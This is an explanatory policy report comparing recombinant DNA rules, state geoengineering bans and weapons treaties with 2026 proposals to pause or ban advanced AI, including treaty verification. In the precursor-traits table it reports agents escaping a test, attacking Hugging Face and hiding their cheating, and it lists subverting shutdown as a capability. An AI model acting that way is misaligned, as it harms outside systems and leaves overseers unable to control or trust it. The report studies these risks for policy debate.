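Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. The leading Senate bill, from Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, would have created a national commission to license the research, whether publicly or privately funded. It would also have let cities and states keep stricter rules. A House bill from Paul Rogers of Florida would have given less power to local governments. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills became law.

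Biologists had lobbied hard against the bills. Many had supported the 1974 pause, but they did not want a permanent federal regulator or a patchwork of city ordinances. They also had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut infections reviewed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. The strain had lived in laboratories for so long that it could hardly survive in the human gut, and attempts to make it dangerous by adding genes from harmful strains had failed. Cohen also showed that bacteria could join foreign DNA inside their own cells. Supporters of the research took this to mean that what scientists were doing in test tubes already happened in nature, although Cohen had treated the bacteria with chemicals to make them take up the DNA.

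Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH later ran a more direct test. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 bacteria. Working in a P4 laboratory, they gave the living bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. Mice are very easy to infect with polyoma, but these mice did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the viral DNA could infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics replied that even this showed a new route to infection. Still, the experiment was a deliberate attempt to produce the feared result, and the danger turned out to be much smaller than that of the natural virus.

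NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and several more times up to 1982, by which point most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Lobbying and the Falmouth findings better explain why the bills failed in 1977, since the polyoma results did not appear until 1979. The prospect of bacteria that made insulin also gave legislators a commercial reason not to slow the field down.

Vermeer reports that the episode is widely seen as a success. It showed that temporary rules need not become permanent. NIH could revise its guidelines without a vote in Congress, and the rules allowed enough research for scientists to test whether the danger was real. A complete ban would have ruled out the mouse experiment. But those who judged the evidence were largely those who wanted to do the work, and the favorable result for one weakened strain did not prove that every later use would be safe. Biologists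 today are trying to repeat the early part of this history by warning about mirror organisms before anyone has built one.

### Mexico's announcement on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method would release particles into the stratosphere, as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. That eruption cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for two years, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Nobody has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that could affect the climate.

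In 2022 the startup Make Sunsets used balloons to release a few grams of sulfur dioxide over Baja California Sur. ETC Group's *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023), a statement by a campaign group, describes a "two-man startup" that had neither permits nor the consent of local Indigenous people. The company had no results to report because it had not monitored or recovered the balloons.

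On 13 January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry and science council said they would ban solar geoengineering experiments and stop any in progress (Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023)). The statement explicitly targeted research, unlike the American laws that followed. The ministry and council cited the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious risk before they have proof of harm. They also cited an international moratorium, probably a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention, which isn't binding and exempts small scientific studies.

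But the announcement was a press release, and a second release that April, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), repeated the policy. In *Geoingenieria Climatica*, a set of slides on the government's position, Avila lists treaties that might apply and concludes that Mexico would need a national agreement on particles in the stratosphere. Mexico had therefore announced a ban before settling its legal basis. Still, the government gave up almost nothing by announcing it, since the only known experimenter was a tiny foreign company that was able to launch its balloons elsewhere and did so.

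### The American state bans

Three American states have enacted bans. All three cover cloud seeding as well as solar geoengineering.

| State | In force since | Maximum penalty | Notable provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | July 2024 | Criminal fine of $10,000 a day; civil penalty of $25,000 a day | No exceptions in the act |
| Florida | July 2025 | Five years in prison; fine of $100,000, or $5,000 for aircraft operators | Monthly airport reports; old licensing system repealed |
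| Louisiana | August 2025 | None in the act; general air pollution penalties may apply | Exceptions for firefighting, farming and forestry below 1,000 feet; old licensing system repealed |

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) forbids releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida and Louisiana used nearly the same words and added "climate". Tennessee's act sets no penalty itself, but it is part of the state's air quality law, which sets the fines in the table.

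The act's preamble claims that the federal government or its agents may be conducting geoengineering experiments by dispersing chemicals. Tennessee would have trouble enforcing the ban against them, because states generally can't regulate federal operations without the consent of Congress, and the law is uncertain even for private pilots. In an opinion reproduced in Ezel's *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general concluded that the state could probably enforce the ban against releases from the ground, but that federal aviation law might override it for some releases in flight.

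The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) is much harsher. Each violation is a separate felony. Every airport open to the public must report monthly on aircraft with equipment that could be used for weather modification, and the state can withhold transport money from airports that don't. The ban on private conduct relies partly on this funding limit. The act also appears to have removed the state's old duty to study weather modification, judging by how it renumbers the clauses that follow.

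The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 95 (SB 46)* (2025) directs residents to report sightings of suspected weather modification to the environment department, which must publish the reports. Gizmodo's *Louisiana House Passes Legislation to Fight Weather Controlling Chemtrails* noted that the bill carried no fines. But Louisiana, like Tennessee, put its ban in its air pollution law, which already had general penalties.

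### Do the state bans cover research?

None of the three enacted bans mentions or exempts research, but they apply only to releases into the air, so computer modeling and indoor laboratory work remain legal. Hester and Segall warn that badly written bills could cover a university researcher running a climate model, which may be true of some proposals.

Outdoor experiments are harder to classify. Suppose a university team releases a kilogram of chalk dust from a balloon to measure how the particles spread. The team could argue that it was only taking measurements and that a kilogram of dust could not affect the temperature. A team that sprays sea salt into a cloud to see whether it becomes brighter would have a weaker defense, because it intends to change how much sunlight gets through. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* lists Florida's law as a ban on implementation, not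 research. That reading would exempt the chalk experiment more clearly than the cloud one. Few university lawyers would approve either experiment while the law's scope is uncertain, because the scientist would risk five years in prison.

Geoengineering bans have stopped little research so far because little was being done. *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, an advocacy article from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a count of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which scientists have completed three. Local opposition has been a more immediate obstacle. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously against a University of Washington cloud-brightening test, mainly because the researchers had not told the city about it well in advance.

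### Did the bans pass because no industry stood to lose?

Most state bills to ban geoengineering did not pass. Hester and Segall count 133 since 2023, in 38 states, and only three states have enacted outright bans. *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026), a tracker run by SRM360, a nonprofit that covers the technology, showed the same three at the end of July 2026. This record is evidence against the common explanation that the bans passed easily because no large industry opposed them.

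The 2026 sessions were particularly disappointing for supporters of state geoengineering bans. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills in 29 states, of which one became law. It doesn't name that bill, and it still lists only three states with bans. It may mean a New Hampshire resolution opposing geoengineering. Citizens Count's *HR 35 (2026)* (2026) labels the resolution as law, but only the House passed it, and a resolution doesn't forbid anything. Arizona came closest to a fourth ban. Both chambers passed a bill that would also have stopped public universities from giving grants to develop the technology. The governor vetoed it on 12 March as "a solution to a non-existent problem", according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1278/H.B. 2042*.

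The explanation better accounts for which states adopted bans. Five of the 38 states (Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming) have active cloud-seeding programs, and none of them has enacted a ban. In February 2026, Wyoming's House rejected one by 24 votes to 38, while money for cloud seeding advanced (Wyoming Public Media, 2026). KSL's *Utah lawmakers shoot down bill targeting 'chemtrails'* reports that Utah's legislators also rejected a bill. Both states have large Republican majorities, and Republicans sponsored most of these bills, so party control alone can't explain the result.

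The numbers are too small to prove much, though. If the three bans had been distributed at random among the 38 states, there would still have been about a 65 percent chance that none fell in the five states with cloud-seeding programs. Of the 33 states without such programs, 30 also didn't enact a ban, so the absence of an industry removed one obstacle but wasn't enough to get a ban passed.

The opposing interest doesn't have to be big. Nine states together planned to spend at least $20 million on cloud seeding in 2024, which is tiny by the standards of most industries. But the customers were farmers and state water agencies, whom legislators already knew and trusted.

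### Beliefs about aircraft trails

Much of the demand for geoengineering bans comes from the belief in "chemtrails". When water vapor in a jet's exhaust freezes, it leaves a white streak called a contrail. Believers think the streaks contain chemicals that the government or a secret organization is spraying on people. Hester and Segall report that about a tenth of Americans hold this view and that anti-vaccination groups have coordinated campaigns for the bans.

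Belief in chemtrails was explicit in the legislative debates. Florida's House passed its ban 82 to 28, and Florida Politics' *'This bill is crazy'* described the targets as including "so-called 'chemtrails'". Wyoming's bill would have required its environment department to find out who was making them. But some supporters have more ordinary reasons, as people can reasonably object to a private company releasing chemicals above their land without asking, and the federal law on weather modification only requires operators to report their activities.

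A ban can't satisfy people who believe in chemtrails, because contrails continue after it takes effect. Airlines aren't breaking the law, because ordinary exhaust has no "express purpose" of changing the weather. Florida has documented no violations, as expected in a state where nobody had applied for a weather modification licence in 68 years. In 2026 the sponsor of Louisiana's ban proposed a bill to widen it. According to a summary by LegiPlex (2026), the bill names burning fuel as a forbidden way to disperse chemicals. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) reports that The GeoFight, a conservative group led by lawyers who claim that aircraft are spraying toxins, began preparing lawsuits the same year against companies that hope to reflect sunlight.

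Hester and Segall propose permits for large releases instead of bans. Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough adopted a permit law on 20 October 2026, after the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker had surprised residents with tests near the town of Homer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls the law a model for other governments, but Segall wrote the paper, so the praise isn't independent. Nobody yet knows how the borough will decide on an application. The law does at least address residents' complaint that nobody had told them about the tests.

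### How weapons treaties treat research

Governments have also used treaties to try to prevent physical harm. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

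The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't name research among the activities it forbids. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the final text left this out. The omission reflects the difficulty of telling weapons research from medical research. Scientists have to grow anthrax and learn how it kills whether they want to make a vaccine or a weapon. The work differs in its purpose and in how much anthrax they produce. National laws apply the ban to individuals, and in the United States a person who develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life.

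The Biological Weapons Convention was relatively easy to adopt because its main sponsors did not expect to lose much. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want poorer countries to learn how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and Russia, can veto an investigation. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing company secrets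 and work on biological defense.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare their stocks of chemical weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals. An international agency in The Hague sends inspectors. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member, though none ever has.

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates research by quantity. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, and only for research, medicine or protection against attack. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it. The negotiators evidently accepted that they could not check every laboratory, so they concentrated on the amounts an army would need.

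By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. That total excludes undeclared weapons. Syria used sarin after joining the treaty, and in 2018 attackers in England used a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Inspections therefore achieved a great deal, but mainly with governments that were willing to disarm.

### The secret Soviet biological program

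The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that took formal responsibility for the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. Around 1973, a year after signing, it began a large new weapons program under the cover of a civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax and prepared to produce smallpox by the tonne.

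The expansion happened partly because Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government was building laboratories to make germs more dangerous while its delegation at Asilomar was agreeing on precautions against accidents.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit the site, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had violated the convention. An American team then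 mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found most of them in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

The ban had not prevented the Soviet program, and without inspections other governments could not establish whether the Soviet Union was complying. Inspections might not have solved the problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers in Iraq than any treaty would have given them, and Iraq still concealed its production of biological weapons until 1995. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small sample of germs is enough to restart a program. Still, inspections would have made the Soviet program more expensive and harder to hide, which might have kept it smaller.

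### What separates the three groups

| Restriction | Who asked for it | Who lost by it | How anyone checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | Biologists, then some residents | Laboratories working with viruses and human genes | University committees; threat to grants | Pause of seven months; strict rules until about 1982, milder ones since |
| State geoengineering bans | Activists and legislators, many worried about chemtrails | Startups and possible field researchers | Reports from residents and, in Florida, airports | Since 2024 or 2025 |
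| Biological weapons ban | Governments | Military laboratories | No inspections | Since 1975, with a Soviet violation from the start |
| Chemical weapons ban | Governments, with support from chemical companies | Military programs; companies with inspection costs | Declarations and inspections | Since 1997 |

Of the rules in the table, only those on recombinant DNA were loosened in response to evidence. The biologists who had raised the alarm were also able to withdraw it, and other people mostly believed them. It is hard to think of an experiment that would loosen a geoengineering ban. Federal agencies have already explained contrails, and people who distrust those agencies take the explanation as further proof of a cover-up. The state bans are meant to protect health, but like moral prohibitions, they seem hard to loosen with evidence.

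Companies burdened by weapons treaties did not always oppose them. Large chemical companies supported the chemical weapons treaty despite the cost of inspections, partly because it limits trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. American drug companies, which feared losing trade secrets, were much less supportive of inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

Compliance was easiest to check where researchers wanted to publish. A scientist who broke the NIH rules would have had to describe the experiment to get credit for it. Soviet biological weapons scientists did not need to publish, and their program came to light mainly because one of its directors left the country. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, can look for tonnes of material and the plants that produce it. AI companies that keep their methods secret would be hard to check, much as the Soviet program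 was.

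## Proposals to pause or ban advanced AI development

Proposals to restrict AI range from bans on particular uses to bans on research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Most would not ban research, partly because it is hard to monitor.

### Banned uses and blocked releases

The European Union's AI Act is the narrowest of these measures and the only one in force. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and predicting from someone's personality alone whether they will commit a crime. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's disclosure rules.

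These bans don't apply to laboratory research. The Act exempts models built solely for science, as well as research, testing and development that happen before a system goes on sale or into use, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris can therefore build an emotion detector for offices and publish a paper on its accuracy. A company would break the law only if it sold or used the detector.

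In the United States, the Senate draft of September 2026 would apply when a company wants to release a model. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, the government could block certain models it judges unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three senators are running the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In September they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

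In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar duty of care and a similar limit on releases. Two years later, senior Republicans in Washington were helping to draft a federal version in exchange for overriding state laws.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would require federal testing. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to suggest what to do if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and the bill's text on Congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the options.

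An important gap in a power to block releases is that a company could still use a blocked model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. The House plans of November 2026 focus more on this internal work. Trahan wants evaluators inside the largest companies, as well as the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend dangerous models.

In early November, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

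Casar said a "skinny bill" on the subject might even win Republican support, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to a much broader bill he had already introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders. The skinny bill would need a more precise rule that specifies how much AI assistance is allowed, because engineers at the leading companies already use AI to write most of their code.

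### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause and has proposed a delay instead of a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

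Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months and uses each one to develop the next. If all work stopped during a waiting period of two or three months, the cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months, and four generations would take 32 to 36 months instead of 24. The real delay would be shorter because engineers could keep working with the older model, so the wait would slow self-improvement without stopping it. It would improve safety only if evaluators could find a serious problem in that time and officials then acted on it, which is why the power to block training matters more than the wait itself.

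David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and assessments do cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But the charge fits the waiting period less well, because a wait would delay whichever company had just built the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up.

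### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development for a time. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them:

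- It has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

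The pause would end once the department issued the rules, so its length would depend on who ran the department. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and one that favored the industry could end it within months by issuing weak ones.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as forced dissolution and loss of charter.

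### Would the bill ban today's models?

The first definition depends heavily on the word "match". Researchers usually call a system that equals people across most tasks artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and reserve "superintelligence" for one that surpasses them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra would count as a banned superintelligence under the summary's wording.

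Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report based on an advance copy of the bill, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which would be a harder standard to meet. Even so, a prosecutor could argue that current models already outperform nearly everyone in mathematics and programming, and that these and similar fields count as a "broad range". A company would reply that its model still fails at long, loosely defined projects that an ordinary employee can manage.

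No current model clearly meets the second definition, and it would be difficult to prove that one did, because nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity. "Undermining" the government is a looser standard, and a model that could break into federal computers might meet it.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so it doesn't rely on either definition. It lists six, and according to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. There is already evidence on several of the six.

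| Precursor trait | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR's estimate that AI use explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |
| Deceiving humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating |
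| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, which suggests that they take the risk seriously |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear, because the answer depends on whether editing its own instructions or software counts |

The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Their statement supports a broad reading of the trait about automation, under which all the leading models would be illegal, though a court might read it as covering only a system that could run the whole research process without people. The word "possess" would also cover anyone who had downloaded a prohibited model, and "fund" would cover investors.

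Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The second objection is particularly serious for AI because a company could commit a crime just by finishing a training run that it knew was likely to produce a dangerous trait.

Supporters can answer that a ban is useless if it takes effect only once superintelligence exists, just as prosecutors can charge someone with building a bomb before it explodes. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the new department would be responsible for removing dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair many existing models. The bill, as Reason describes it, is stricter than that. If the sponsors want to keep today's products legal, they will need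 to exempt them or raise the threshold for each trait.

Some critics accept part of the plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

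### A draft treaty that would restrict research worldwide

A national ban would leave other countries free to continue, so some researchers want a treaty. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Countries would lift the halt once scientists had a long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

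The draft regulates training by the amount of computation:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's disclosure rules begin. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

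Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other hardware, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group could train small models but would struggle to exceed the upper limit.

Limits on computation don't last if the methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level at which monitoring ends. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation required to about a seventh. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

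1. training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to build;
2. ways to train a model across scattered computers or to evade the limits on computation;
3. better manufacturing of AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the proposed treaty, an international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited, and could later move the boundary between the two. Scientists could do controlled research as long as their government monitored it and let the office review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it by funding, teaching, supervising or publishing it. The treaty therefore combines a ban with a funding limit and a secrecy rule. These duties would apply even if a company in one country hired a researcher in another to use chips in a third. National embryo laws,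 by contrast, mostly let scientists do research abroad that they could not do at home.

A hospital team training a model to read X-rays could continue, because the draft encourages research on specific applications. A team that found a way to train chatbots with half the computation would almost certainly be doing prohibited research. Research on why large training runs sometimes fail might fall between the two, and the office could plausibly treat it as controlled.

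Researchers can't always tell which category a project belongs in before they see the results. The inventors of the transformer were mainly working on machine translation, a specific application. Under the draft treaty, they could have begun the work legally and ended it with a prohibited discovery. The draft requires secure channels for reporting such accidents, but a researcher would have to recognize the discovery and then give it up. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is much easier to apply.

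Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that governments could misuse its monitoring powers. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest starting with information exchanges and building up in stages.

### Checking whether anyone is breaking the rules

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with a treaty like this one. Scher considers five of them useful precautions but not verification in the usual sense.

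| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | Small projects leave few traces |
| Monitoring known organizations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, review before publication | Misses organizations that inspectors don't know about |
| Checking what known chips are doing | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods | Misses hidden chips |
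| Stopping the spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for algorithms and model weights | Delays secret projects without revealing them |

Small projects are the hardest to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett estimated the computing power behind each innovation from the original papers and found that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

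Eight H100s fit in a single server and cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. Scher considers a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". The draft treaty would not require the owner to declare it, since eight chips is half the limit. The owner would break the law only by running a banned experiment, and inspectors would probably find out only if someone told them or the researcher published the result.

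However, engineers report that many methods that improve small models, such as those trained on eight chips, fail on large ones. If a secret team had 20 promising methods, of which two would work at full scale, it would have to train much bigger models to find those two. Even with 16 chips, a single run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years. If the team instead rented time in a monitored data center, inspectors could check the training code and notice an unfamiliar method. Verification is therefore much more likely to catch a secret project when it tests its methods at scale than when it first develops them.

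Barnett's figure of one-half could be too high or too low. He counted only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing, and he left out closed models and later stages of training. His sample also goes back to 2016, and the amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would be easier to detect. But researchers with few chips would look for ideas they could test with little compute.

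A ban would deter many people even if violations often went undetected. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the estimate speculative. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

Scher considers a government with a secret data center the most serious problem, because it could both find new methods and test them at scale. At present it would also need skilled people, and any of them might talk, as the head of a Soviet biological weapons institute did after defecting in 1989. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project may need almost no one who could inform on it.

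### Does the power to restrain AI shrink with time?

The growing role of AI in research is one reason some people want governments to act soon. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which governments can find and monitor.
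2. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, so governments would find it much harder to control its use.
3. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
4. Governments therefore need to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.
5. That becomes harder every year as chips spread and training methods improve.
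6. Nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance, so governments should prepare early.

The third step is the strongest, because it depends on a basic property of software that no treaty can change. The fifth is well supported, but the rate of change it describes is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold drop would take just over four years at the slowest rate and less than 14 months at the fastest.

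The sixth step could justify acting at almost any time, since a government that can't identify the danger point never knows whether it is too early to act. Barnett's recommendations are modest enough to reduce this problem. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep their manufacture concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor their use. Those measures would make a later pause easier without starting one now, although a chip registry would cost money and give governments information they could misuse.

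Political support for restraining AI may also grow as governments' technical ability to control it declines. Barnett expects companies to gain influence and the public to grow dependent on AI, but he accepts that job losses and misuse could turn people against it. In 2026, several accidents and a burst of progress led some industry leaders to ask for limits.

The draft treaty's verification plan assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues judged this to be true in August 2025, but METR's estimate of November 2026 suggests that it no longer is. A treaty signed today would probably have to monitor how people use existing models, which the drafters had hoped to avoid because such monitoring is more intrusive and less reliable.

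### Local votes on data centers

Restricting data centers, the buildings that house AI chips, has proved much more popular than restricting research. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

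These measures restrict an input to AI research, since developers need data centers to train their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centers nationally until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

But the local votes against data centers are weak evidence that people would support a ban on AI research. Opponents complained mostly about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and they could have made the same complaints about a data center for streaming films. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a noisy data center nearby without losing access to it, because the company will build elsewhere, whereas a research ban would affect the chatbot itself. The towns that voted were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the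 ballot only where residents have already organized.

The votes show that opposition to AI companies can cross party lines. Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both campaigned against data centers. That alliance could help supporters of a pause, but its members would still have to agree on what to pause and why.

### Supporters, opponents and status in December 2026

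| Proposal | Supporters | Opponents and critics | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses | European Parliament and member states | Civil liberties groups that wanted fewer exceptions for police | In force since February 2025 |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating it | Hard to identify without a text | Not enacted; no text public by mid-September |
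| House plans | Trahan; Casar for a ban on self-improvement | Companies that want one national standard | Plans for the Congress that meets in January |
| Amodei's law for frontier developers | Amodei | Sacks | A proposal, not a law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar, some AI company employees | Marcus; the Alliance for Secure AI withheld its endorsement | Introduced in September; lapses in early January |
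| Draft treaty | Its authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Trump opposes global control of AI | No government has adopted it |
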